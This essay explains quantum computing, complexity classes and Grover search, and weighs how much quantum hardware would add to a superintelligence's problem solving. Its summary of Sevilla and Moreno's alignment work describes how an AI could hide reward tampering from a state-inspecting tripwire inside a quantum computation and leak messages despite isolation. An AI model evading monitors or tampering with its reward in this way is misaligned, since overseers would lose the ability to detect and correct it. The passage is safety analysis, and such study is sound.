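# What quantum computing could and could not add to a superintelligence's problem solving

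## How a quantum computer works and how problems are ranked by difficulty

A quantum computer holds information in the states of quantum systems, such as trapped atoms, particles of light or small superconducting circuits, and computes by changing those states under the laws of quantum mechanics. An ordinary computer, or classical computer, stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. Physicists including Richard Feynman and David Deutsch proposed quantum computers in the 1980s. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor gave them a potential practical use by devising a method for factoring large numbers fast enough to break codes that protect bank cards and much else.

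A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. It could run entirely on classical chips, as current AI systems do, and still use a quantum computer for particular jobs. The quantum computer's usefulness would depend on which problems it solves faster, and by how much. The rules of quantum computation and computational complexity theory both help answer that question. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that ranks problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as they get larger.

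### Qubits, amplitudes and gates

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Two complex numbers describe it, an amplitude $a$ for the outcome 0 and an amplitude $b$ for the outcome 1. The probability of each outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so $|a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$. When both amplitudes are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring it produces 0 or 1 with those probabilities and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so measuring it again reveals nothing more about $a$ and $b$.

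Amplitudes can be negative, unlike probabilities, and quantum computing depends on this difference. A gate changes the amplitudes of one or a few qubits by a fixed rule. One of the most common is the Hadamard gate, which turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into one with amplitudes $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1. It turns a qubit that is definitely 1 into one with amplitudes $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1. In either case, measuring the qubit straight afterwards gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

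If a qubit starts at 0 and goes through the gate twice, with no measurement in between, it can reach the final outcome 1 by two routes. On one, the qubit passes through 0, and the amplitude is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$. On the other, it passes through 1, and the amplitude is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = -\frac{1}{2}$. The two add up to zero, so the outcome 1 never occurs. The two routes to the outcome 0 each contribute $+\frac{1}{2}$ and add up to 1, so the outcome 0 is certain. Physicists call the cancellation destructive interference and the reinforcement constructive interference. A second flip of an ordinary coin leaves the result as random as the first did, because the probabilities of different routes are never negative and so can't cancel.

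Measuring the qubit between the two gates would ruin the effect. The qubit would then be definitely 0 or 1, so only one route would remain, and the result after the second gate would again be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

### Why trying every answer at once fails

Two qubits need four amplitudes, one for each possible outcome (00, 01, 10 and 11), and $n$ qubits need $2^n$. In *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) calculated that 1,000 particles need about $10^{300}$ amplitudes, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A single operation can alter all of them. This led to the popular belief that a quantum computer tests every possible answer to a problem at once and then reports the right one. A machine that really did this could, in Aaronson's example, search every mathematical proof of up to a billion symbols.

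The first half of the belief is partly true. Suppose a problem has $N$ possible answers. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit creates an equal superposition of all the answers, each with amplitude $1/\sqrt{N}$. The machine can then run a checking procedure on this superposition and mark every answer as "right" or "wrong". A single run therefore appears to perform $N$ checks.

A measurement at the end yields only one answer, together with its mark, and each answer has probability $1/N$. If one of a million candidates is right, it appears on average once in a million runs. Picking a candidate at random and checking it on a laptop has the same chance of success.

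So a useful quantum algorithm needs further gates between the checking and the measurement, to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. This is hard because the designer has to arrange the cancellation without knowing which answers are wrong, and so must rely on some regularity in the problem. Shor's method works because factoring reduces to finding the period of a repeating pattern, and interference works well on such patterns. When a problem has no regularity to exploit, Grover's algorithm, a general search method, still offers a more modest gain.

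### Polynomial and exponential time

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how the number of elementary steps grows with the size of the input, $n$, which might be the number of digits in a number or of towns on a map. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It runs in exponential time if they grow like $2^n$. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the gap looks like this:

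| Input size $n$ | Time for $n^2$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware does little to increase the input size that is practical in the right-hand column. In 13 days, a machine a million times as fast could handle an input of size 70 instead of 50. A better algorithm can move a problem to a different column, and for certain problems a quantum computer makes such an algorithm possible.

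Theorists treat a problem as feasible for computers if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Richard Jozsa, a pioneer of quantum computing interviewed in *What can quantum computers do?* (Freiberger, 2015), called polynomial time "a mathematical model for feasible computing". The model has limits, since an algorithm that took $n^{100}$ steps would count as feasible but be too slow to use. Some growth rates are also faster than every polynomial but slower than $2^n$.

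### The main classes of problem

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. The classes here contain yes-or-no problems, and a "problem" means an infinite family of cases (every possible map, say, not just one). A problem's class depends on the worst case of each size, so a problem can belong to a class known to be hard even though most of the cases people meet in practice are easy.

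**P** contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, such as checking whether a road map connects every town to every other. It is not always obvious that a problem is in P. One example is pairing everyone in one group with a willing partner from another. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that trying all the pairings means going through $n!$ possibilities. For two groups of twenty, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Yet introductory algorithms courses teach a polynomial-time method.

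**BPP** contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The answer must usually be correct with probability at least 2/3, and taking the majority vote of a hundred repetitions brings the chance of error below one in a thousand. The standard example was testing whether a number is prime. In the 1970s Robert Solovay, Volker Strassen and Michael Rabin found fast tests that relied on random choices, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one that needs no randomness, which put the problem in P. Most theorists expect that every problem in BPP is also in P, so that P = BPP, but no one has proved it. OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic* that a proof of P = BPP was not among them.

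**NP** contains the problems for which a classical computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if that evidence is hard to find. One example is whether a given large number has a factor below some limit. Finding such a factor may take a very long time, but a single division can confirm it. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without being given any evidence.

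The **NP-complete** problems are the hardest in NP. Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin developed the theory of these problems in the 1970s. Examples include packing boxes of various sizes into a car boot and colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, because a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into any NP-complete one, such as map colouring. Factoring is in NP, but few theorists think it is NP-complete, and much confusion about quantum computers comes from overlooking this.

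Whether P equals NP remains open. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, listed it in early November among the questions AI had not settled. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

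Older accounts, including Aaronson's 2008 article, state that every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time. That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short logical conditions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed, and both results have computer-checked proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's version grows like $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, slightly slower than $n$. The running time is still far above any polynomial. The algorithm also has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$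 variables and clauses.

**BQP**, the quantum version of BPP, is the set of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a correct answer at least two times in three. The factor question above is the best-known example. Nobody knows a polynomial-time classical algorithm for it, and the security of many card payments has depended on no such algorithm existing.

**QMA** is the quantum version of NP. A quantum computer checks the evidence, which is itself a quantum state and might take exponentially many numbers to write down. For example, the problem might be to decide whether the atoms in a cooling magnet can settle into a state with energy below a given level, or whether every state has energy clearly above it. If the checker is given the low-energy state, it can measure the energy, but finding or preparing that state may be very hard. The general form of this question,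 the local Hamiltonian problem, is complete for QMA, just as map colouring is for NP.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy in chess on a very large board, with a reasonable cap on the number of moves. A computer can explore the possible games one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, but the number of games is astronomical.

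### What is known about how the classes fit together

Theorists have proved this chain, in which each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{BPP} \subseteq \mathrm{BQP} \subseteq \mathrm{PP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE}$$

The first two inclusions are easy to prove. P lies in BPP because a computer that can flip coins can also run programs that don't use them. BPP lies in BQP because a quantum computer can run any classical program and produce coin flips with Hadamard gates.

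PP resembles BPP, except that the chance of a correct answer need only exceed one half, by however small a margin. It is useful as an upper bound rather than as a realistic model of computing, because detecting a tiny margin could take exponentially many repetitions. Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang proved that BQP lies within PP, and Fortnow and Rogers later sharpened the result in *Complexity limitations on quantum computation*. PP also contains QMA, which in turn contains both NP and BQP.

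BQP lies in PSPACE because a classical computer can calculate the amplitude of any outcome one route at a time. In the example with two Hadamard gates, the amplitude of the outcome 1 was a sum over two routes. A circuit with $T$ such gates has at most $2^T$ routes, and the amplitude of any outcome is the sum of their contributions. The classical computer can work out one route, add its contribution to a running total, erase the scratch memory and go on to the next. This takes exponential time but very little memory.

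The chain does not show whether BQP is larger than BPP, that is, whether quantum computers can solve any yes-or-no problem in polynomial time that classical computers cannot. Nobody has proved that it is. Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), explain that a proof is difficult because it would also show that P differs from PSPACE, a question that has been open since the 1960s. The case for quantum speedups in factoring therefore rests on decades of failure to find a fast classical method, which is good evidence but not a proof. The chain also does not show whether BQP contains the NP-complete problems, though most theorists think it does not.

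### Why a quantum computer cannot compute the uncomputable

There are problems that no classical computer can solve, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in all cases. A device that could would be a hypercomputer, and people sometimes hope that quantum mechanics might make one possible.

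A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem, because a classical computer can imitate any quantum computer. The most direct way is to store all $2^n$ amplitudes of the $n$ qubits, update them gate by gate, then add up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and print the more likely answer. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a classical computer could solve it too by imitation, which Turing proved impossible. This argument holds as long as the numbers defining each gate are computable, as they are for every standard set of gates.

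An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the time and memory needed can quickly become impractical. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle. Fifty qubits take about 18 million gigabytes, and 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the visible universe. Some methods do much better on particular circuits, but no known method is fast for all of them. A quantum computer would therefore let a superintelligence work out more in a given time, but it would not solve any problem that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with enough time and memory. The added speed could still matter a great deal in practice, since an answer that takes 40 trillion years is of no use.

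Real hypercomputers would need different physics. One proposal fits infinitely many steps into a finite time by making each step shorter than the last. Aaronson objects in his 2008 article that time, as physicists currently understand it, seems to stop being continuous on scales of around $10^{-43}$ seconds.

### Counting questions instead of steps

Because proofs about running time are scarce, theorists often use a simpler setting called the query model, or black-box model. An algorithm in this model can learn about the input only by making queries, and theorists count the queries and ignore all other work. For example, a classical search for the owner of a phone number in a printed directory of $n$ entries may need $n$ look-ups, because the entries are sorted by name rather than by number. Theorists can prove limits on both classical and quantum algorithms in this model.

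The limits are guaranteed to hold only when an algorithm treats the problem as a black box. Real problems come with a formula, a map or a piece of code that an algorithm can inspect, and inspecting it sometimes changes the result. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described an example. IP is the class of problems in which a checker with limited time can verify an answer by questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. IP equals PSPACE, so it contains BQP. Yet Bouland, Huang and three colleagues constructed a black box relative to which BQP is not inside IP. A quantum limit in the query model is therefore strong evidence about methods that ignore a problem's inner workings, but weaker evidence about the problem itself.

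### Physical and logical qubits

These definitions assume perfect qubits, but real qubits are prone to errors. A stray interaction with the surroundings acts like an unwanted measurement, which is enough to spoil the cancellation an algorithm depends on, as with the two Hadamard gates. Engineers therefore distinguish a physical qubit, which is one noisy device, from a logical qubit, which is encoded in many physical qubits to protect it from errors. A fault-tolerant machine can run long computations reliably even though its parts sometimes fail. In theory, this is possible if errors are rare enough. In the draft of *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, Aaronson put the threshold at perhaps one unwanted interaction per qubit in every 100 clock cycles, depending on the assumptions. An algorithm that calls for 1,000 qubits normally needs 1,000 logical qubits, which may require vastly more physical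 ones.

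## Three views of what a superintelligence would gain

Researchers who agree about the complexity classes still disagree about how much a quantum computer would help a superintelligence, and their views fall roughly into three groups. The broad-gain view is that quantum hardware could help create a superintelligence, or make an existing one far more capable in general. The selective-gain view is that it would bring enormous gains on a few kinds of problem, quadratic gains on search (about $\sqrt{N}$ steps instead of $N$), and little elsewhere. The small-gain view is that it would add little in practice.

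### The broad-gain view

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated that matching the human brain would take between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second, and asked when ordinary chips would get there. He mentioned quantum computing only in a note on what might keep hardware improving in the longer term, listing "molecular nanotechnology and maybe quantum computing". Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, credit him with linking superintelligence to quantum technology in 1998, which is a much stronger claim than the one he made.

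The paper also makes a more general argument about speed. If an AI that matches a human is moved to hardware twice as fast, it thinks twice as fast, and a few more doublings produce what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence". This argument doesn't carry over to quantum computers, because they don't speed up every program.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) later claimed more for quantum computing. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had argued that certain problems would stay out of reach however fast an AI became. Yampolskiy replied that most limits from computational complexity belong to current models of computation, and that machines could avoid them by switching to quantum computing or perhaps hypercomputation. He accepted that undecidable problems, such as the halting problem, would remain undecidable. But most theorists expect NP-complete problems to stay hard for quantum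 computers, so Yampolskiy overstates what they could add.

The best recent statement of the view is *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), by the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. They argue that information always takes the form of some arrangement of matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. They therefore expect the most advanced AI systems to end up using the richest set of operations that physics allows.

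This is a good argument that an AI with both kinds of computer would have more options than an AI with only one. It doesn't show how many tasks would benefit, or whether the benefit would cover the cost. The argument could also extend to computers based on physics beyond quantum mechanics. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers theories that might allow such computers to be stronger, and so allow stronger machine learning, though no experiment supports such a theory.

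Spiropulu and Neven's more specific arguments concern data and training. A model trained on chemical data can be only as accurate as the data, and classical computers struggle to calculate how strongly interacting electrons behave. A quantum computer could supply better data by simulating those electrons. In one of their examples, fusion researchers need to know how quickly the electrons in a reactor's hot, dense fuel slow down a fast alpha particle. Experiments under those conditions last a billionth of a second or less, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could feasibly simulate the process instead.

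A quantum computer might also train neural networks faster. Suppose a network has about $n$ adjustable weights and goes through $n$ training examples $t$ times. Classical training takes about $t \cdot n^2$ steps, while a proposed quantum algorithm for certain networks would take about $n + t \cdot \log n$. With a trillion examples, each classical pass takes about $10^{24}$ steps. The quantum algorithm would take $10^{12}$ steps to load the data once and then, ignoring constant factors, about 40 steps for each pass.

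However, the algorithm needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a fault-tolerant version without using too many resources. They point to other methods that save memory or communication without QRAM.

The broad-gain view is for now a forecast, and Neven and Spiropulu are fairly open about the gaps in their case. In their summary of quantum machine learning, they note that speedups better than quadratic exist only for very specific optimisation problems, and that loading data may cancel out other gains. On whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice, they write, "We don't know yet." Both also have a professional stake, Neven through Google and Spiropulu as co-founder of a quantum networking company. The consultancy Gartner (2026) found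 no peer-reviewed result showing a quantum advantage on AI work in commercial use, and does not expect quantum computers to be ready for such work this decade.

### A philosophical argument against it

Grabowska and Gunia reject the idea that quantum computers could lead to superintelligence. They consider three routes.

The first view concerns an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Grabowska and Gunia tie this to growth in computing power and argue that quantum computers would make the difference only if they broke through the limits on classical machines. They give reasons why this can't happen. Physics limits how much information a finite region of space can hold, so a qubit can't store infinite information, even though its amplitudes can take infinitely many values. Measuring $n$ qubits yields at most $n$ bits, by Holevo's theorem. Finally, a classical machine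 can simulate a quantum one, so neither can perform hypercomputation.

The second route is to speed up existing AI methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error. Researchers have found quadratic speedups for the learner's own decisions, but it still has to act in the world and wait for the result, and a quantum processor does not shorten that wait. The third route supposes that minds depend on quantum effects, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed. Grabowska and Gunia find no good evidence for this. They note that quantum computers excel at factoring, but people are no better at it than one would expect of a classical brain.

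The argument about the first route is the weakest part because it assumes that a superintelligence must compute the uncomputable, which nobody has shown. A machine that only did feasible things faster could still contribute, and Grabowska and Gunia grant that quantum computers may be exponentially faster in special cases. They also wrongly claim that BQP does not overlap with NP, when both classes contain all of P and the factor question.

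Their conclusion also shifts. In the introduction they claim that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence at all, while in the abstract they claim only that it will not come "solely through quantum technologies". The second claim is much easier to accept. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes 372 major mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, and the AI systems behind them run on classical chips. Very capable AI evidently doesn't require quantum hardware. But this doesn't settle what an existing superintelligence would gain from a quantum computer, which Grabowska and Gunia hardly discuss.

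### The selective-gain view

Many complexity theorists hold this view, and Scott Aaronson is its best-known advocate. One reason is that interference gives very large gains only when a problem has a pattern to exploit. Factoring has such a pattern, and quantum computers are well suited to simulating molecules because they work by the same quantum laws. Most computing tasks have nothing comparable. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, gives the example of a mobile puzzle game, which a quantum computer could run only by going through the same steps as an ordinary one.

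Theorists can make part of this precise in the query model. Suppose a yes-or-no question is defined for every possible input, with no guarantee that the input follows a pattern. If a quantum algorithm can answer it with $q$ queries, a randomized classical algorithm needs at most about $q^4$. For several years, theorists knew only that the exponent for the largest possible gap was between 3 and 4. Aaronson reports that one of the October 2026 proofs settled it at almost exactly 4. This limit doesn't apply to period finding, the core of Shor's factoring method, because its input is guaranteed to repeat.

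Such limits apply to every algorithm that learns about its input through queries, including any that a superintelligence might invent. However, a superintelligence could find usable structure in problems that people now treat as having none, so the list of problems with very large gains may grow.

People can hold this view without being sceptical about the hardware. In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson (2026) warns of a quantum computer able to break codes. He compares himself to someone who spent twenty years telling his neighbours that there was no wolf near the town, and was accused of crying wolf when he finally pointed to one.

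Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, applied a similar view to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They summed up quantum computing in three heuristics:

- **Speedup:** a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster.
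- **Obfuscation:** nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running, because measurement disturbs the state and quantum mechanics forbids copying it.
- **Isolation:** a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without at least part of its state becoming classical.

From the first, they concluded that researchers can treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up some algorithms. It might create a "compute overhang", in which methods that were once too slow suddenly become practical. They did not expect it to produce new ideas about what intelligence or alignment is, because quantum computing had so far helped only with problems that people had already defined precisely.

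The obfuscation heuristic leads to their main exception. Some safety proposals rely on a tripwire, an alarm that goes off if an AI tries to tamper with its reward signal. If the alarm works by inspecting the AI's internal state, a quantum computation could hide the tampering. The AI would also have an innocent excuse for keeping information in superposition, since quantum speedups depend on it. Isolation would not stop an AI running on a quantum computer from sending a message out, because it could do so by letting part of its state become classical.

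Sevilla and Moreno judged these worries minor, partly because most alignment research in 2019 concerned designing an AI's incentives rather than monitoring its behaviour. The more developers rely on monitoring, the weaker that reason becomes. Much also depends on whether an advanced AI would itself run on quantum hardware or would be a classical program that sends particular tasks to a quantum computer, which they left open. In the second case, overseers could still inspect everything outside those tasks. Their heuristic also gives only an upper limit on the speedup, and few theorists expect quantum computers to reach it on NP-complete problems.

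### The small-gain view

People reach this view by three separate arguments, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the others.

The mathematician Gil Kalai and the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov see noise as the main obstacle to quantum computing. Kalai accepts that a perfect quantum computer would factor large numbers quickly, but thinks that physical devices can't reach the low error rates that good error correction requires. Dyakonov doubts that engineers could ever control a system described by so many continuous amplitudes.

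Computing researchers Torsten Hoefler and Matthias Troyer argue that even if error correction works, each protected operation will take far longer than an operation on an ordinary chip, so a quadratic speedup may save time only on runs too long to be practical. Troyer works on quantum computing at Microsoft, and both researchers see promise in it for chemistry and materials science, where the speedup may be much larger. Selective-gain theorists can accept most of this. In *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Aaronson insists that the quadratic speedup is real, and adds that complexity theorists have long known that constant factors and error correction can outweigh such gains.

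The last argument is that classical methods keep improving, which shrinks a quantum computer's advantage. The theoretical chemist Garnet Chan and his colleagues looked for evidence of an exponential quantum advantage in finding the lowest-energy states of molecules. They did not find it across chemistry in general, though they allowed that smaller speedups might be useful. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommending products that came close to matching a well-known quantum one, a kind of result theorists call dequantization.

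A superintelligence would change the weight of these arguments. If Kalai is right about noise, the obstacle is physical and no amount of intelligence would remove it. Slow hardware is partly an engineering problem, which a superintelligence might reduce. The argument from classical methods could become stronger, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding better classical algorithms. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, a post on the blog Quantum Frontiers, suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might predict the behaviour of molecules and materials without a quantum computer, but may need one to generate enough accurate training data.

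### Where the views part

Some problems would stay hard with any computer, because the difficulty is missing information. The AI researcher Mantas Mazeika gives forecasting as an example, and points out that a superintelligence that can't see half the chessboard can still lose. For problems where computation is the bottleneck, the three views differ over these questions:

- Does the quadratic gain on search survive the cost of error correction and slow operations?
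- Can a quantum computer solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time?
- Which kinds of structure allow superpolynomial speedups, and how many useful problems have them?
- Will post-quantum codes hold against a superintelligence with a quantum computer?
- Can classical methods, including AI, predict molecules and materials as well as a quantum computer could?
- Do quantum computers find better solutions to practical optimisation problems?
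- Can they take in ordinary data fast enough to speed up machine learning?
- Can engineers build large fault-tolerant machines, and how soon?
- Would a superintelligence discover important quantum algorithms that people have missed?

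## Searching without clues and the quadratic limit

In some problems, a wrong guess gives no hint about where the right answer lies. Someone who has forgotten the code to a good safe can only try one code after another, because a code with one wrong digit fails just like any other wrong code. With $N$ possible codes, this takes about $N/2$ tries on average. Grover (1996) showed in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* that a quantum computer can do it in a number of tries proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The computer must run the test as a program on a superposition of candidates, so the method would not open a physical safe. But it applies to almost any puzzle whose answers a program can check, which makes it the most widely usable quantum speedup known.

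### Grover's algorithm step by step

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Create an equal superposition of all $N$ candidates, so that each has amplitude $1/\sqrt{N}$.
2. Run the check on the superposition and flip the sign of the right answer's amplitude.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the mean, so that an amplitude $a$ becomes $2m - a$, where $m$ is the mean of all the amplitudes.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. The computer repeats the round a set number of times and then measures the qubits.

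The computer can flip the sign of the right answer without knowing in advance which candidate it is. It keeps a spare qubit with amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1, and the check swaps the qubit's 0 and 1 whenever a candidate passes. The swap reverses the sign of the qubit's state, and the minus sign attaches to the candidate that caused it. The computer must also run the check backwards to clear its scratch work, because any left over would differ between candidates and stop their amplitudes from interfering. Step 3 doesn't use the check, only Hadamard gates and another sign flip that is the same for every problem.

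With four candidates, one round is enough:

| Stage | Each of the three wrong answers | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal superposition | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| After the sign flip | $1/2$ | $-1/2$ |
| After the reflection | $0$ | $1$ |

After the sign flip, the mean amplitude is $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4}$. The reflection changes the amplitude of each wrong answer to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0$ and that of the right answer to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} = 1$, so a measurement is certain to find the right answer. A classical search of four items needs 2.25 checks on average and three at most.

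Larger searches take more rounds. With a million candidates, every amplitude starts at 0.001. Each early round adds about 0.002 to the right answer's amplitude, or $2/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ candidates, so it reaches about 0.003 after the first round and 0.005 after the second. The probability of finding the answer is the square of its amplitude, so after $k$ rounds it is about $4k^2/N$ while $k$ is small. After $k$ classical tries the probability is only $k/N$, and this difference produces the quadratic speedup.

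Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, worked out the exact probability of success after $k$ rounds:

$$p_k = \sin^2\big((2k+1)\theta\big), \qquad \text{where } \sin\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The probability of success comes closest to 1 after about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ rounds. For a trillion candidates ($N = 10^{12}$), that is about 785,000 rounds, compared with an average of 500 billion checks for a classical search.

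The sine also means the algorithm can run for too long. After twice the right number of rounds, the amplitude has fallen back and the chance of success is close to zero. The right number depends on how many answers there are, since a search with $t$ answers needs only about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N/t}$ rounds. Boyer and colleagues give the example of about a million candidates ($2^{20}$), where 804 rounds almost certainly find a single answer. If there are four answers, 804 rounds succeed less than once in a million attempts. When the number of answers is unknown, the computer can pick the number of rounds at random from a range that grows after each failure, and the total number of rounds still grows only like $\sqrt{N/t}$.

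### Why no quantum algorithm does better

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that every quantum algorithm for blind search needs a number of queries (uses of the check) at least proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

The argument compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no candidate passes the check and one in which a single candidate $x$ passes. The algorithm can find $x$ only if the two runs end in clearly different states, and those states can diverge only when the algorithm queries $x$, because the runs are otherwise identical.

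Suppose that in the run with no right answer, the $i$-th query places amplitude $\alpha_i(x)$ on candidate $x$. If $x$ does pass the check, the query flips the sign of that part of the state and so moves the two runs apart by at most $2|\alpha_i(x)|$. The gates between queries are the same in both runs and can't change the distance between them. After $T$ queries, the distance $D(x)$ therefore satisfies

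$$D(x) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^{T} |\alpha_i(x)|$$

In any one query, the squared amplitudes of all the candidates add up to at most 1. The algorithm can put a large amplitude on one candidate only by reducing the amplitudes of others, and it has no clue to which candidate is correct. With $N$ candidates, the typical amplitude is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the typical distance after $T$ queries is at most about $2T/\sqrt{N}$. To make that distance large enough to detect, $T$ must be of the order of $\sqrt{N}$.

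Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, made the result exact. Adding up the squares of the distances over all possible answers gives

$$\sum_x D(x)^2 \le 4T^2$$

To name the right answer with certainty, the algorithm must end in perfectly distinguishable states for different answers, which requires the sum to be about $2N$. That gives a minimum of about $0.71\sqrt{N}$ queries, slightly below Grover's $0.785\sqrt{N}$. The bound is lower because it treats the two runs as moving apart in a straight line. Quantum states always have length 1, so they move apart along an arc, which is longer. Zalka closed the gap by accounting for the arc. For any number of queries up to about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$, Grover's algorithm has the highest possible chance of success.

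Stopping early, checking the result and starting again after a failure cuts the average number of rounds by about 12%, from 804 to 706 for the search of $2^{20}$ candidates. An unlucky search can take longer than it would have without stopping early.

### Why intelligence does not get round the limit

The bound applies only to the number of queries, so it holds however much computation an algorithm does between them, and however ingenious that computation is. Zalka also showed that measuring some qubits partway through and adapting the algorithm to the results doesn't help. A superintelligence searching without any clues would therefore need as many queries as anyone else with a quantum computer.

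A superintelligence could, however, discover clues that make the search faster. Finding one entry in an unsorted list of a trillion takes 785,000 rounds of Grover's algorithm, but if the list is sorted, a classical computer can find the entry in 40 look-ups by halving the list each time. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) notes that because Grover's algorithm is already optimal, going faster requires changing the problem. For example, a modified algorithm needs somewhat fewer queries if it only has to find the section of the list that holds the item.

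Like other limits in the query model, the bound does not establish how many real problems are blind searches. Bennett and colleagues noted that it rules out only black-box methods for NP-complete problems.

### Many machines at once

Classical search speeds up in proportion to the number of processors, so a thousand processors that each take a thousandth of the candidates finish a thousand times sooner than one. Quantum computers can divide the list in the same way, but $S$ machines that each search $N/S$ candidates need $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N/S}$ rounds, so the time falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. For a trillion candidates, 10,000 quantum computers would need about 7,850 rounds each, which is only 100 times faster than one machine.

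Zalka proved that no other arrangement of the machines does better, even if they share entangled states (joint quantum states that can't be described one machine at a time). Consistent with this, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's AI agents designed parallel search circuits, they only matched the best known method for finding a single item.

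As a result, the quantum advantage shrinks as both sides add machines. One quantum computer searching a trillion candidates needs about 640,000 times fewer checks than one classical processor. With a million machines on each side, each quantum computer makes only about 640 times fewer checks than each classical processor. An AI developer or a superintelligence would probably have many classical processors, so the shrinking advantage matters more for them than for someone with a single computer.

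### Speeding up good guesses

Trying every candidate is seldom the best method. People and AI systems use heuristics, rules that make good guesses without any guarantee. *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (Brassard, Høyer and colleagues, 2000) showed how to combine heuristics with Grover's idea.

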